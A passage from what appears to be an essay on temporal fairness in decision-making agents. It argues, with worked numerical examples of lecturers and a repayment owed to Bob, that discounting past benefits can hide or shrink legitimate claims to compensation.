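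Torres, Zehtabi and colleagues (2024), in *Temporal Fairness in Decision Making Problems*, give an example of how discounting the past can hide an inequality. Over four semesters, one lecturer has taught 8.5 courses and another 3.5. From then on, both teach the same number. The researchers' fairness score, where 1 is perfectly fair, reaches 0.99 after 2 semesters if the past-discount factor is 0.25, after 5 if it is 0.5, and after 26 if it is 0.9. The first lecturer has still taught five more courses than the second, so a manager judged on this score could raise it just by waiting, without correcting the imbalance.

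Kumar and Yeoh cite research showing that people forgive old wrongs more easily and care less about distant events. This may help explain why people would accept a system that forgets, but, as with surveys about the future, it doesn't show that they are right to. A better reason to discount the past is that some benefits wear off. A doughnut eaten last year doesn't make anyone less hungry today, so it has little bearing on who should get the next one. But other benefits last or grow. A child who missed two years of school may fall further behind each year, and a discount factor below 1 would shrink her claim as her disadvantage grew. An agent that tracked people's current needs could treat the two cases differently.

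The main reason to use forgetting is therefore convenience. Convenience can justify using it in training if someone checks the results against the full record. It is a weaker reason to deny a person compensation, especially when keeping the full record would cost almost nothing.

Discounting the future reduces the weight of outcomes that the agent can still change. Nobody can change what Alice has already received, so discounting the past only affects who has the stronger claim to the next unit. An agent that maximised the total benefit wouldn't need to remember past benefits, because they are the same whatever it does next. The past is also finite at any given date, so nobody needs to discount it to avoid an infinite sum.

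A future discount disadvantages people who benefit late, a past discount disadvantages people who went without early on, and the same person can lose from both. Suppose an agent has wrongly given Bob 10 units too few and is deciding whether to plan a repayment in 20 rounds. With a future discount factor of γ = 0.9, the repayment is worth only 1.2 units today, so the agent has little reason to plan it. With a past discount factor of γp = 0.9, Bob's claim will also have shrunk to 1.2 units by the time the repayment is due.
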